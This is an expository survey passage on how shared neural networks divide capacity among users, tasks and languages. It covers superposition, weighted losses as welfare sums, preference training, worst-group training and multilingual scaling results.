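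A low C_i also does not mean that the network serves a feature badly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the compression experiment with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent from 99% of inputs. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for possibly unrepresented features, so counting by capacity alone would have classed all 160 as dropped. But the squared length of their directions averaged about 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature stored cleanly in its own dimension. The layer represented all 160, each overlapping slightly with many others. More generally, Shi and colleagues note that C_i describes a layer's geometry and does not establish how accurately the network can recover a feature or whether it uses the feature at all.

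The two designs also divide capacity differently among equally important features. In the quadratic network with a kurtosis above 3, N equally important features get D/N of a dimension each. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU network on 10,000 features that were equally important and equally common, with about 50 present in each input. In narrow layers, the features split into a group that the network represented well and a group with directions close to zero. Because the features were identical, only chance can have determined which group each one joined. The well-represented group grew with the width of the layer until it included every feature, at a width roughly proportional to the number of features present at once, with a logarithmic correction. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to be represented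 well in a narrow layer. Even when the objective weights all users equally, a shortage of capacity can therefore make the model slightly worse for every user or leave some users not served at all.

### Several tasks sharing one layer

In the linear network of Hu and colleagues, k tasks share a layer of q units. This is closer to the situation of several users, because each task has its own loss. Each task also has its own output weights, called a head, which turn the shared layer's output into a prediction. The head identifies the task, so any remaining competition between tasks is for capacity.

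For input x, the prediction for task i is xᵀW a_i, where W contains the parameters of the shared layer and a_i those of the task's head. Each task has a best linear prediction, ŷ_i, a vector with one entry per training example. No linear network can remove the error that remains at this prediction, so the tasks compete only over how close their predictions get to their own ŷ_i. A shared layer of q units confines all the predictions to a space of q dimensions. Training determines this space, and each head produces the point in it nearest to its own target ŷ_i.

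If q is at least k, the space can contain all the targets, so the tasks don't compete and any positive training weights give the same result.

If q is smaller than k, and no target is a mixture of the others, the network can't fit every target exactly. We can scale each target by the square root of its training weight and make the results the columns of a matrix. Minimising the weighted loss then means finding the closest matrix of rank q, one whose columns are all mixtures of q patterns. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the solution keeps the q strongest patterns from the original matrix's singular value decomposition and drops the rest. So capacity goes to the patterns that account for most of the weighted targets, and a task benefits to the extent that its target contains them.

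The case of two tasks and one shared unit is easy to draw. Let both targets have length one. The network picks a single direction, and the share of each target that it fits is the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the target. This gives:

| Training weights | Fit with targets at right angles | Fit with targets 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | any split that adds up to 100% | 75% and 75% |
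| 60:40 | 100% and 0% | 88% and 59% |
| 70:30 | 100% and 0% | 95% and 46% |
| 100:0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 25% |

When the two tasks' directions are at right angles, the shares of their targets that the network fits always add up to 100%, so shifting fit toward the task with the larger weight always lowers the weighted loss. Even weights of 51 to 49 give that task the whole capacity. When the directions are 60 degrees apart, the best direction for the first task also partly suits the second, so the network fits a quarter of the second task's target even when that task has no weight.

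If the tasks are users, a low training weight does little harm to someone whose needs resemble those of the majority, but a small difference in weight can make someone with unrelated needs lose everything. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to how well the model serves each user. Measurements on multilingual models, discussed later, better show how real networks divide their capacity.

### Balanced outcomes that no weights can select

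Three tasks and one shared unit are enough to produce a balanced outcome that weighted sums miss, like the model with losses of 0.6 and 0.6 in the earlier example. If the three targets have length one and each pair is about 104 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.25), one direction fits 36% of every target, and this outcome is on the Pareto front. Another direction fits 83% of the first target and 21% of each of the other two, and by symmetry similar directions favour the second and third.

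No choice of weights makes the balanced network the best. Its weighted fit is 36% whatever the weights, while the three lopsided networks average 42%, so at least one of them always does better.

The geometry behind this comes from the heads, which can multiply the shared unit by a negative number. A target that points away from the chosen direction therefore fits as well as one that points towards it. Each pattern of signs produces a different curved surface of achievable outcomes, and Hu and colleagues show that one shared unit gives 2^(k−1) of these surfaces. A weighted sum can select an outcome only if a plane, tilted according to the weights, touches the achievable region there and leaves the whole region on one side. The balanced outcome lies in a valley where surfaces meet, and any plane through it cuts into the region.

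Weighted sums can reach the whole front if some of the targets can be reversed so that no two are more than 90 degrees apart. With two tasks this is always possible. In the example with three, reversing one target brings it to about 76 degrees from each of the others, but those two remain 104 degrees apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary, under mild assumptions about the shape of the front. They don't need those assumptions for three tasks. If the targets are random, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially with the number of tasks. The three robot-arm tasks in their experiment did not meet the condition.

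However, an equal outcome can be worse for every task than an unequal one. The vectors in Hu and colleagues' illustration have pairwise cosines of about −0.44. With these vectors, the equal outcome fits only 22% of each target, while an unequal network fits 96%, 24% and 24%, so the equal outcome is not on the Pareto front. Their theorem doesn't depend on this illustration.

Hu and colleagues propose training several networks and picking one at random for each request. Each task's expected loss is then the average of its losses under the different networks. Averaging fills in the valleys, so weighted sums can reach every point on the new front. In the example, an equal chance of each lopsided network gives every task an expected fit of 42%, better than the balanced network's 36%.

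But this equality holds only on average, since any single request gets a fit of either 83% or 21%. Randomisation also uses extra capacity, because it needs three networks with one shared unit each. A single network with three shared units would fit all three tasks completely. If each request's task is known, the service can use the network that suits it instead of choosing one at random, which raises the fit to 83%. Randomisation is most useful when a service has to use the same network for every task at any one time.

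Another option is to change the objective. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) describes the Tchebycheff objective, which minimises the largest of the weighted losses, as a common alternative to the weighted sum. With equal weights, the largest loss is 64% of a target for the balanced network and 79% for a lopsided one, so this objective selects the balanced network. It applies the worst-off rule from welfare economics to losses. If only such an objective can select an outcome, no set of weights can be inferred from that outcome, whereas the style s = 0.2 implied a weight of 0.8 for user A. This complicates the later question of whether training implies welfare weights.

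### What the two models omit

Both models have a single shared layer. Adding more linear layers to the network of Hu and colleagues would change nothing, because any deep linear network reduces to the same form. Real networks have nonlinear steps between layers and use them to compute new features from stored ones, which takes more room than storage. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, the width a layer needs to store the answers grows with the logarithm of their number, while the width a network needs to compute them grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. Users may therefore compete over computation even when the network has plenty of room to store what they each need.

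Nonlinearity can also remove competition between tasks. Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with n × k hidden units can fit n training examples for each of k tasks perfectly, which shrinks the Pareto front to a point. For 100 tasks with a million examples each, the network would need 100 million hidden units. The construction works by memorising the examples, so it is a poor guide to how very large models behave on requests they haven't seen.

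Neither model accounts for limited data. Scherlis and colleagues average the loss over all possible inputs, and Hu and colleagues analyse only the loss on the training examples. So neither model can represent B being served worse because B supplied few examples. Both also leave out the main benefit of sharing parameters, since no task in either model does better when trained with others than it would alone. In real networks, A's examples can teach the model something that B's were too few to teach.

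Finally, both solutions describe the best parameters for an objective, and gradient descent doesn't always find them. Elhage and colleagues had to train some of their two-dimensional networks several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* gives an example in which, from certain starting points, gradient descent on a weighted sum never reaches the preferred point on the front. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting values sometimes placed several features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training then kept them there. Features that serve different users can therefore end up sharing a neuron even when the network has room to separate them.

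## Average training loss as a welfare sum weighted by share of the data

In the linear network with two unrelated tasks, training weights of 51 to 49 were enough to give one task all the capacity. Few developers set such weights for their users, but ordinary training still weights users unequally because it minimises an average over examples, and some users supply more examples than others.

Let a training set hold N examples, n_g of them from group g, and let L_g be the average loss on that group's examples. The losses within the group add up to n_g·L_g, so the average over the whole set is

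L = (1/N) Σ n_g L_g = Σ (n_g/N) L_g.

The average training loss is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by that group's share of the data. This identity holds for any model, any loss and any division of the examples into groups. If user A supplied 80% of the examples and user B 20%, training minimises 0.8·L_A + 0.2·L_B. With one shared style s, the minimum is at s = 0.2, the value from which we earlier inferred a weight of 0.8 for A.

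### What it takes to call the sum utilitarian

The training objective sums losses on examples, not people's well-being, so calling it utilitarian requires several assumptions. Rosenfeld and Xu's reading of accuracy as welfare requires that people have equal weights, that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone, that people benefit from correct predictions about themselves, that the only outcomes are a correct or an incorrect prediction, and that the prediction directly determines what happens to the person.

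The assumption that accuracy is equally valuable to every user is the hardest to accept for a chatbot, since a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film title. Rosenfeld and Xu consider multiplying each person's accuracy by its value to that person, but point out that users would then have a reason to exaggerate that value.

A more general argument starts from the outcome. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, consider a planner dividing a limited good among people to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. They prove that, for any set of predictions that minimises a loss, some welfare weights would lead the planner to choose the same allocation. At the planner's optimum, a little more of the good adds the same weighted utility whoever receives it, so each person's weight is k/m_i, where m_i is the person's marginal utility and k is a constant.

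These weights depend on the utility function the analyst assumes. If one person receives twice as much as another and utility is the logarithm of the amount, the first person's weight is also twice as large. If utility is the square root of the amount, it is only 1.4 times as large. The proof also does not depend on how the predictions arose, so it would give weights for an allocation chosen at random too. It shows that a planner could have chosen the outcome, which is much weaker than showing that training weighted people in those proportions.

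Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, objects to an earlier step, the conversion of losses into utilities. There is no clearly neutral way to do it, and some losses have no upper limit, so subtracting them from a constant can give negative utilities, which most welfare functions can't handle. Cousins instead aggregates the losses directly into a measure of overall harm called malfare. Standard axioms of welfare economics, with two more about units and scale, make it a weighted generalised mean of the losses,

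(Σ w_g L_g^p)^(1/p),

where the weights w_g add up to one. Fairness, in the sense that making losses more equal around the same average never increases malfare, requires p to be at least 1. As p grows, malfare approaches the loss of the worst-off group. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, minimising it gives:

| p | Style s | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
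| 2 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Infinity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training is the case p = 1, where a group gets no extra weight for being badly served.

### Training counts examples, not people

Suppose 90 users of a chatbot each rate one answer and 10 enthusiasts each rate 20. The enthusiasts are a tenth of the raters but supply 200 of the 290 ratings, or 69% of the data. Each enthusiast has 20 times the weight of an ordinary rater in the average training loss, and people who use the chatbot but never rate anything have no weight.

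The same thing happens in pretraining, where the average usually runs over tokens, so the writer of a long document counts for more than the writer of a short one.

A developer who knows who gave each rating can divide its weight by the number of ratings that person gave, which reduces the enthusiasts' share of the weight to 10%. This correction is impossible if the ratings are anonymous. It also makes the average less precise. If the ratings are independent and equally noisy, the weighted average of all 290 is about as reliable as an equally weighted average of 110.

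Theorists often assume that users contribute equal amounts of data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), for example, assumes that every user provides the same number of comparisons. Its results describe a population of people, so they apply to a real dataset only if the dataset's contributors resemble that population.

### How the loss function resolves disagreement

Data shares alone don't determine the outcome. Suppose 90% of the examples have a target output of 0 and 10% have a target output of 1, and the model must give everyone the same output y, from 0 to 1.

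Suppose 90% of the data favours an output of 0, 10% favours 1, and the model gives a single output y between them. With squared loss, training minimises 0.9y² + 0.1(1 − y)², and the best output is the mean, 0.1. With absolute loss, it minimises 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y) = 0.1 + 0.8y, and the best output is the median, 0. Doubling the minority's share to 20% would raise the best output under squared loss to 0.2 but leave it at 0 under absolute loss. Under absolute loss, the best output stays at 0 as long as the share favouring 1 is below half, and jumps to 1 once that share exceeds half.

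A language model normally predicts probabilities instead. If 0 and 1 stand for two possible answers, a model trained with the usual loss learns to give the minority's answer a probability of 0.1. A product that outputs the likeliest answer always gives the majority's answer, while one that samples from these probabilities gives every user the minority's answer a tenth of the time. The weights are 90 to 10 in all these cases, but whether the minority gets nothing or a small concession depends on technical choices that developers seldom make with the minority in mind.

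### What preference training computes

Data share also matters when people compare answers instead of supplying them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. They tested this with two groups of users, simulated by GPT-4, who had different tastes. The reward model predicted each group's choices with this accuracy:

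| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss came at the first step, when its share fell from a half to a third. At an accuracy below 50%, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would.

Averaging people's choices is different from averaging their well-being. The Borda count, the voting rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified in preference training, scores an answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the alternatives. Very large gains and losses therefore count for less than in an average of utilities. In the earlier example of college admissions,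 this hurts poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The two methods give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average utility have the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise they can disagree, even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. If users could report numerical utilities, a least-squares fit would recover the average, but users would all need to use the same scale, which they don't need when choosing between two drafts.

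Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. The last column, worked out from their figures, gives the chance that a random user prefers each summary to one of the other two:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
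| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest learned reward. Although its lead is tiny, a model trained only to maximise that reward would always write medium summaries.

The cause is the S-shaped function σ, which converts differences in utility into choice probabilities. A user who gains 1 unit from an answer chooses it 73% of the time, and one who gains 3 units chooses it 95% of the time. Tripling the gain adds only 22 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues approximate the effect as

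P(first answer wins) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) · Var,

where Δ is the average difference in utility between the two answers and Var is how much that difference varies between users. The second term measures the effect of dispersion. It is negative when Δ is positive, because σ flattens out, so disagreement makes the better answer look less good than it is. For short against medium summaries, the average difference alone implies a win rate of 58%. The dispersion term reduces it to 51%, close to the true 49.7%.

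Standard DPO ignores this term. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual estimation methods can't recover it from any amount of anonymous data, but pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person are enough. Recording which labels came from the same person would therefore help with both unequal contributions and dispersion, without requiring names or demographic details.

The Borda count also depends on which drafts the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues give another example in which two answers compete for first place and a third is nobody's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled drafts from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the top two, even with unlimited data. They also estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could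 alter the winner. Most rankings were stable, but a developer can't tell which ones from anonymous comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility this can lose in the worst case. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison and β is large, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best achievable average. RLHF guarantees no more than about 1/β, and far less when it must also stay close to the starting model. Another method achieves the 2/β by choosing a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. These bounds are for the least favourable population, and real populations may lose much less.

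### Data share changes with the quality of service

So far the shares have been fixed. But a company that retrains its model on data from its current users gets less data from the people who leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a loop. If λ_g is the expected number of users in group g, the number in the next round is

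λ_g(next) = λ_g · ν(L_g) + b_g,

where ν(L_g) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and b_g is the number of new arrivals. The company then trains the next model on the new mixture, so each group's weight is its share of the remaining and new users.

In the simplest case Hashimoto and colleagues consider, A's group wants an output of −1, B's group wants 1, and training uses squared loss. With equal numbers of users, the model outputs 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose that a fraction e^(−L) of each group stays each round, where L is the group's loss, so 37% stay at a loss of 1. Suppose also that the two groups gain equal numbers of new users. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unstable. If A's group reaches 52% of the users, the output shifts slightly towards −1, more of B's group leaves, and A's share rises to 52.2% in the next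 round. A's lead grows by about a tenth per round at first. The only other equilibria are models that give one group exactly what it wants.

The result depends on the retention rule and the loss function. If the fraction who stay is e^(−2L), then at the balanced point only 14% of each group stays, and the equal flow of newcomers shrinks a small lead by about a third each round. With absolute loss, no retention rule can preserve the balance, because the larger group gets its preferred output as soon as it is ahead by one user. In general, the balance is more fragile when a gain for one group hurts the other more. Giving the model a signal about the user and enough capacity would weaken the loop, though a shrinking group would still supply fewer training examples.

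*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also assumes that higher losses drive users away, but direct evidence for this is limited. Hashimoto and colleagues tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to type assigned tweets with its help, asked whether they would keep using it, and simulated later rounds from the answers. They did not observe anyone leaving a real service. People may stay with a poor service because they have no better option, or leave for reasons unrelated to its quality.

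The test also showed that loss is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. When the model was trained with a method designed to protect small groups, people typing the African-American English tweets were more satisfied than people typing the other tweets, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

### Choosing the weights deliberately

The simplest remedy is to change how often each group's examples appear. Developers of multilingual models often do this with a sampling temperature T, drawing examples from group g in proportion to n_g^(1/T). With 9,000 examples from one group and 1,000 from another, the result is:

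| Temperature | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| Very high | 50% | 50% |

In a run of 10,000 examples, equal sampling uses each of the smaller group's examples five times on average and leaves out at least 4,000 of the larger group's. The smaller group gains weight but no new information, and the model may start to memorise that group's examples.

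Worst-group training lets the losses determine the weights. Like the Tchebycheff objective, it minimises the highest loss, so the group that is currently worst served gets the most weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. Their groups were combinations of a correct label and a misleading clue, such as water birds photographed on land, which made up 56 of the 4,795 training images of birds. The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training that they stopped early:

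| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Worst-group: average | Worst-group: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst-served groups rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Most of the fall on the bird photographs came from early stopping, which reduced the average to 93.8% even with the ordinary objective. But early stopping or another strong limit on fitting the training data was essential. Without one, ordinary and worst-group training both fitted nearly every training example, and worst-group training reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst-served group in the celebrity data. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, there is no longer a worst group to favour, so changing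 the groups' weights may do little in very large models.

This method requires a group label for every training example. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the need for labels by ignoring examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalising the rest by the square of the excess. In the autocomplete test, this raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the majority. But mislabelled and malicious examples also have high losses, so the method can give them extra weight as if they came from a neglected minority.

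Chakraborty and colleagues apply the worst-off rule to preference training. They start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that best explains that user's choices. They retrain each reward model on its own users and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. They then train the language model, with each update aiming to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The method doesn't need demographic labels, but it does require a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

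On one pair of tastes, a language model trained with the max-min method beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture led to win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the max-min model was trained on users evenly split between the two tastes. A single reward model trained on an even split led to win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. On the other two pairs of tastes, the max-min method's gains over an even split were only 1 to 3 points per group. With GPT-4 as the judge and 50 test prompts, gains that small could easily be due to chance.

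Even in principle, comparisons may not determine which answer the worst-off rule selects, because they reveal differences in a person's utility but not its zero point. Suppose A's utilities for two answers are 5 and 2, and B's are 1 and 2. The worst-off rule selects the second answer, because its minimum is 2 and the first answer's is 1. Adding 4 to both of B's utilities changes none of B's choices, but the minimums become 5 and 2, so the rule selects the first answer. The average favours the first answer in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. This rules out both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare unless something other than comparisons fixes the zero point. One way to fix it is to measure each group's gain over the service it had before.

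### Sacrificing many users for a few

Worst-group training can make a model much worse for many people to make it slightly better for a few. Suppose one model gives 99 users a loss of 0.10 and one user a loss of 0.50, while another gives all 100 users a loss of 0.49. If that one user counts as a group, worst-group training favors the second model, even though the loss for 99 people is nearly five times higher and the loss for the remaining person is only 0.01 lower.

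Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism of the theory of John Rawls, the philosopher who defended the worst-off rule, also applies to their approach. The critics they cite include the economist John Harsanyi, who preferred a utilitarian sum in which extra benefits count for less the better off a person already is.

Malfare with a moderate p offers a similar compromise. At p = 2, the first model has a malfare of 0.11 and the second 0.49, so the first is preferred despite the single user's complaint. With these figures, the second model is preferred only when p exceeds about 228. A developer can therefore give badly served users extra weight without giving them a veto, but has to choose p, which the data don't determine.

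Developers can also set a minimum size for the groups they protect, which Hashimoto and colleagues' method takes as an input. The smaller the minimum, the more weight a few badly served people can receive. A minimum of 5% would prevent one user in a hundred from determining the result, but the guarantee would not cover groups smaller than that.

Another reply is that a small sacrifice by the majority now may prevent a larger loss to the minority later if there is a retention loop, where neglected users leave and their departure makes the next model worse for those who remain. Rawls made a related argument that people are more willing to support an arrangement that looks after the worst off. The retention argument can justify some protection for a shrinking group, but not the exchange in the example, where 99 people have a strong reason to leave.

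Sagawa and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that a model can do better for its worst-served group without lowering average performance much. But their networks had enough capacity to fit nearly all the training examples from every group, and the worst-served groups did badly because the networks relied on misleading clues. If a network is too small to meet everyone's demands, helping the worst-served group means taking capacity from others, and the majority could lose much more.

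## Languages as a measured case of users competing for capacity

Languages are the best-measured case of users competing for a network's capacity. Software can sort text by language, so every training example has a group label, and researchers can compare models on held-out text in each language. They can also train a model on one language alone as a baseline for deciding whether sharing caused negative transfer. In other cases, it is usually hard to measure who loses and by how much, because few datasets record who wanted what and hardly anyone trains a separate model for each user to compare with the shared one.

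### Early measurements

In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained language models on different numbers of languages. Adding languages at first helped those with little text, but beyond a certain number, the results for each language got worse. They called this the curse of multilinguality.

Languages with little training text can lose accuracy too when they share a model. In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020), Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov compared models trained on one language with models of the same design trained on that language and English. On a test of recognising names in text, the single-language models averaged 86.9 out of 100 across six languages, and the bilingual models averaged 84.7. The score for Telugu, which had only 300,000 sentences of training text, fell from 82.1 to 76.2.

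Swahili had even less text, but it gained a point from sharing. The Swahili-only model had started to memorise its few sentences, and adding English counteracted this. French lost 1.5 points by sharing a model with English when all 16 million French sentences were used, but gained 1.5 when Wang and colleagues cut the French data to 100,000 sentences. They also saw conflicting gradients between languages early in training, although, as with the tasks discussed earlier, this doesn't establish the cause. Giving each language some layers of its own recovered most of the loss.

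*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 252 languages and more than 10,000 models, none with more than 45 million parameters. It measured each model's performance in a language by how much text in that language a single-language model of the same size would need to do equally well. For languages with 1 million word-pieces of text, adding text from ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the original language. For languages with 1 billion, adding another billion from ten other languages hurt as much as deleting 63% of the original language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

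The languages in this experiment kept all their text when others were added. Larger networks also reduced the harm and increased the benefit. Both facts suggest a shortage of capacity under the tests set out earlier, at least in networks this small.

### Effective parameters

These comparisons show that some languages do worse when they share a model, but not how a network divides its capacity between them. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) measured this division directly by training more than 200 translation models, ranging from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the models learned two translation tasks at once, such as English to German and English to Chinese.

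To isolate the effect of capacity, Fernandes and colleagues removed the other likely causes of interference. Each task of translating out of English had 600 million sentences, training ran almost until the loss stopped falling, and a tag in the input named the language to translate into. They varied each task's training weight p from 5% to 100%, where p is the probability that a training example came from that task.

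For every weight, the loss on task i fell with the number of parameters N in the same way:

L_i(N, p) = β_i(p) · N^(−α_i) + L_i^∞.

The last term is the loss that would remain however large the network was. The multiplier β_i(p) sets the size of the rest of the loss, and the exponent α_i sets how fast the rest shrinks as the network grows. Changing a task's training weight changed the multiplier, but the exponent and the last term stayed the same within the margin of error. Doubling the network therefore shrinks the rest of a task's loss by the same factor whether the task has 5% or 95% of the weight.

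This regularity allows a simple definition of how much of the network serves a task. The effective parameters of task i, N_eff, are the number that a model trained on that task alone would need to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

β_i(p) · N^(−α_i) = β_i(1) · N_eff^(−α_i),

and therefore

N_eff = (β_i(1)/β_i(p))^(1/α_i) · N.

The fraction N_eff/N depends on the training weight but not on the size of the network. In a made-up example where α_i is 0.25 and sharing raises the multiplier by 19%, the fraction is (1/1.19)⁴, or about one half. The shared network then performs the task as well as a private network half its size, whether it has 100 million or 1 billion parameters.

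In the experiments that translated out of English, the fraction was usually close to the training weight, so a task with weight p did about as well as it would have in a separate network of size pN. Unlike the linear network with one shared unit, where the division was all-or-nothing, the translation models divided their capacity smoothly, and a small change in weight caused only a small change in quality.

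Tasks with very small weights had more effective parameters than their proportional share. With 5% of the weight, German had more than three times as many as a separate model 5% of the size. In a network of 1 billion parameters, German would do as well as in a separate network of more than 150 million, while its proportional share would be 50 million. For translation into English, the multiple was more than six. Fernandes and colleagues don't know whether this larger gain arises because the tasks all produce English or because networks can share what they learn about reading languages more easily than what they learn about writing them.

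As in the earlier examples of negative transfer, whether sharing helped or hurt German depends on the baseline. A private network of 1 billion parameters would handle German much better than the shared model does, but one of 50 million would handle it worse.

The figures for small weights are less certain because, even after a million training steps, the largest models had not completed a full pass through the data for a task with 5% of the weight. Fernandes and colleagues therefore extrapolated the learning curves of two models in each set of experiments to estimate their final values. The experiments also covered only languages with plenty of text. A preliminary test with three target languages matched the predictions based on two, but a commercial model may serve a hundred or more.

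### Which languages help one another

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict ordinary text, which are closer to today's chatbots. It covers 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a dataset of more than 400 languages and tests on 48.

One set of experiments measured how much a partner language helps or hurts. Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion word-pieces of a target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on an even mixture of the target and a partner, and counted how many word-pieces it needed to reach that loss. If d is the 42 billion and T is the bilingual model's total, the transfer score is

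score = −(T − 2d)/d = 2 − T/d.

If T is 84 billion, half of it in the target language, the model needed exactly as much target-language text as it would have alone, so the score is zero and the partner made no difference. If T is 63 billion, the score is 0.5 because the partner's text replaced some of the target's. If T is 105 billion, the score is −0.5 because the model needed more target-language text than it would have alone.

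Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of these scores directly. To fill in the rest of a 38-by-38 grid of languages, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time and used the changes in its loss on the others to predict the remaining scores. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Partner languages slowed learning on average, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

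The scores were also asymmetric. The correlation between the scores from language A to language B and from B to A was −0.11, so knowing that A helps B reveals almost nothing about whether B helps A. Close relatives such as French and Spanish were an exception and usually affected each other about equally. Siboni and Rostami found the same asymmetry between kinds of fine-tuning exercise.

In the linear network described earlier, tasks with similar targets competed less, but the evidence for languages is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that English did worse on the names test when it shared a model with Russian (75.8) than with French (78.6). Chang and colleagues found that similar partners helped languages with little text more than dissimilar ones did, but hurt languages with a lot of text slightly more. Fernandes and colleagues saw no significant difference between pairing German with French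 and pairing it with Chinese. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Russian as the main partner for a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well until the partner took up more than half the training text, when Russian worked slightly better.

Similarity between languages may matter mainly when a language has too little text of its own, which would explain most of these results. A model trained on 600 million German sentences has little left to learn about German from French. The ATLAS results fit less well, since they show an effect of script after tens of billions of word-pieces. But the ATLAS score measures how quickly a model learns, whereas Fernandes and colleagues measured quality when training had nearly finished.

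### The cost of serving more languages

Another set of experiments in ATLAS measured the curse of multilinguality itself. Longpre and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with the same amount of text from each. They fitted the loss on a language with the formula

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. The term with N is the loss due to limited capacity, and the term with D is the loss due to limited data. With one language, K is 1 and the formula reduces to a standard one for single-language models.

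The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Adding languages therefore raises the loss from limited capacity but lowers the loss from limited data, since text in one language teaches the model something about the others. If the number of languages quadruples while N and D stay fixed, the capacity term rises by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the data term falls by about 5%.

A developer who wants to add languages without making any existing language worse can restore each term to its old value. With r times as many languages, this means multiplying N by r^(φ/α) and D by r^(ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues prove that this is also the cheapest way to keep the loss constant if the original model made the best use of its computing budget. For four times as many languages, it takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. The other rows of this table follow from the same formulas:

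| Number of languages | Parameters | Text per language | Total text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.18 times | 83% | 1.66 times | 1.96 times |
| 4 times as many | 1.40 times | 68% | 2.74 times | 3.84 times |
| 10 times as many | 1.75 times | 53% | 5.33 times | 9.33 times |

The developer could instead build four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages. That would take four times the parameters and compute. Sharing one model therefore saves a lot of memory but very little training compute.

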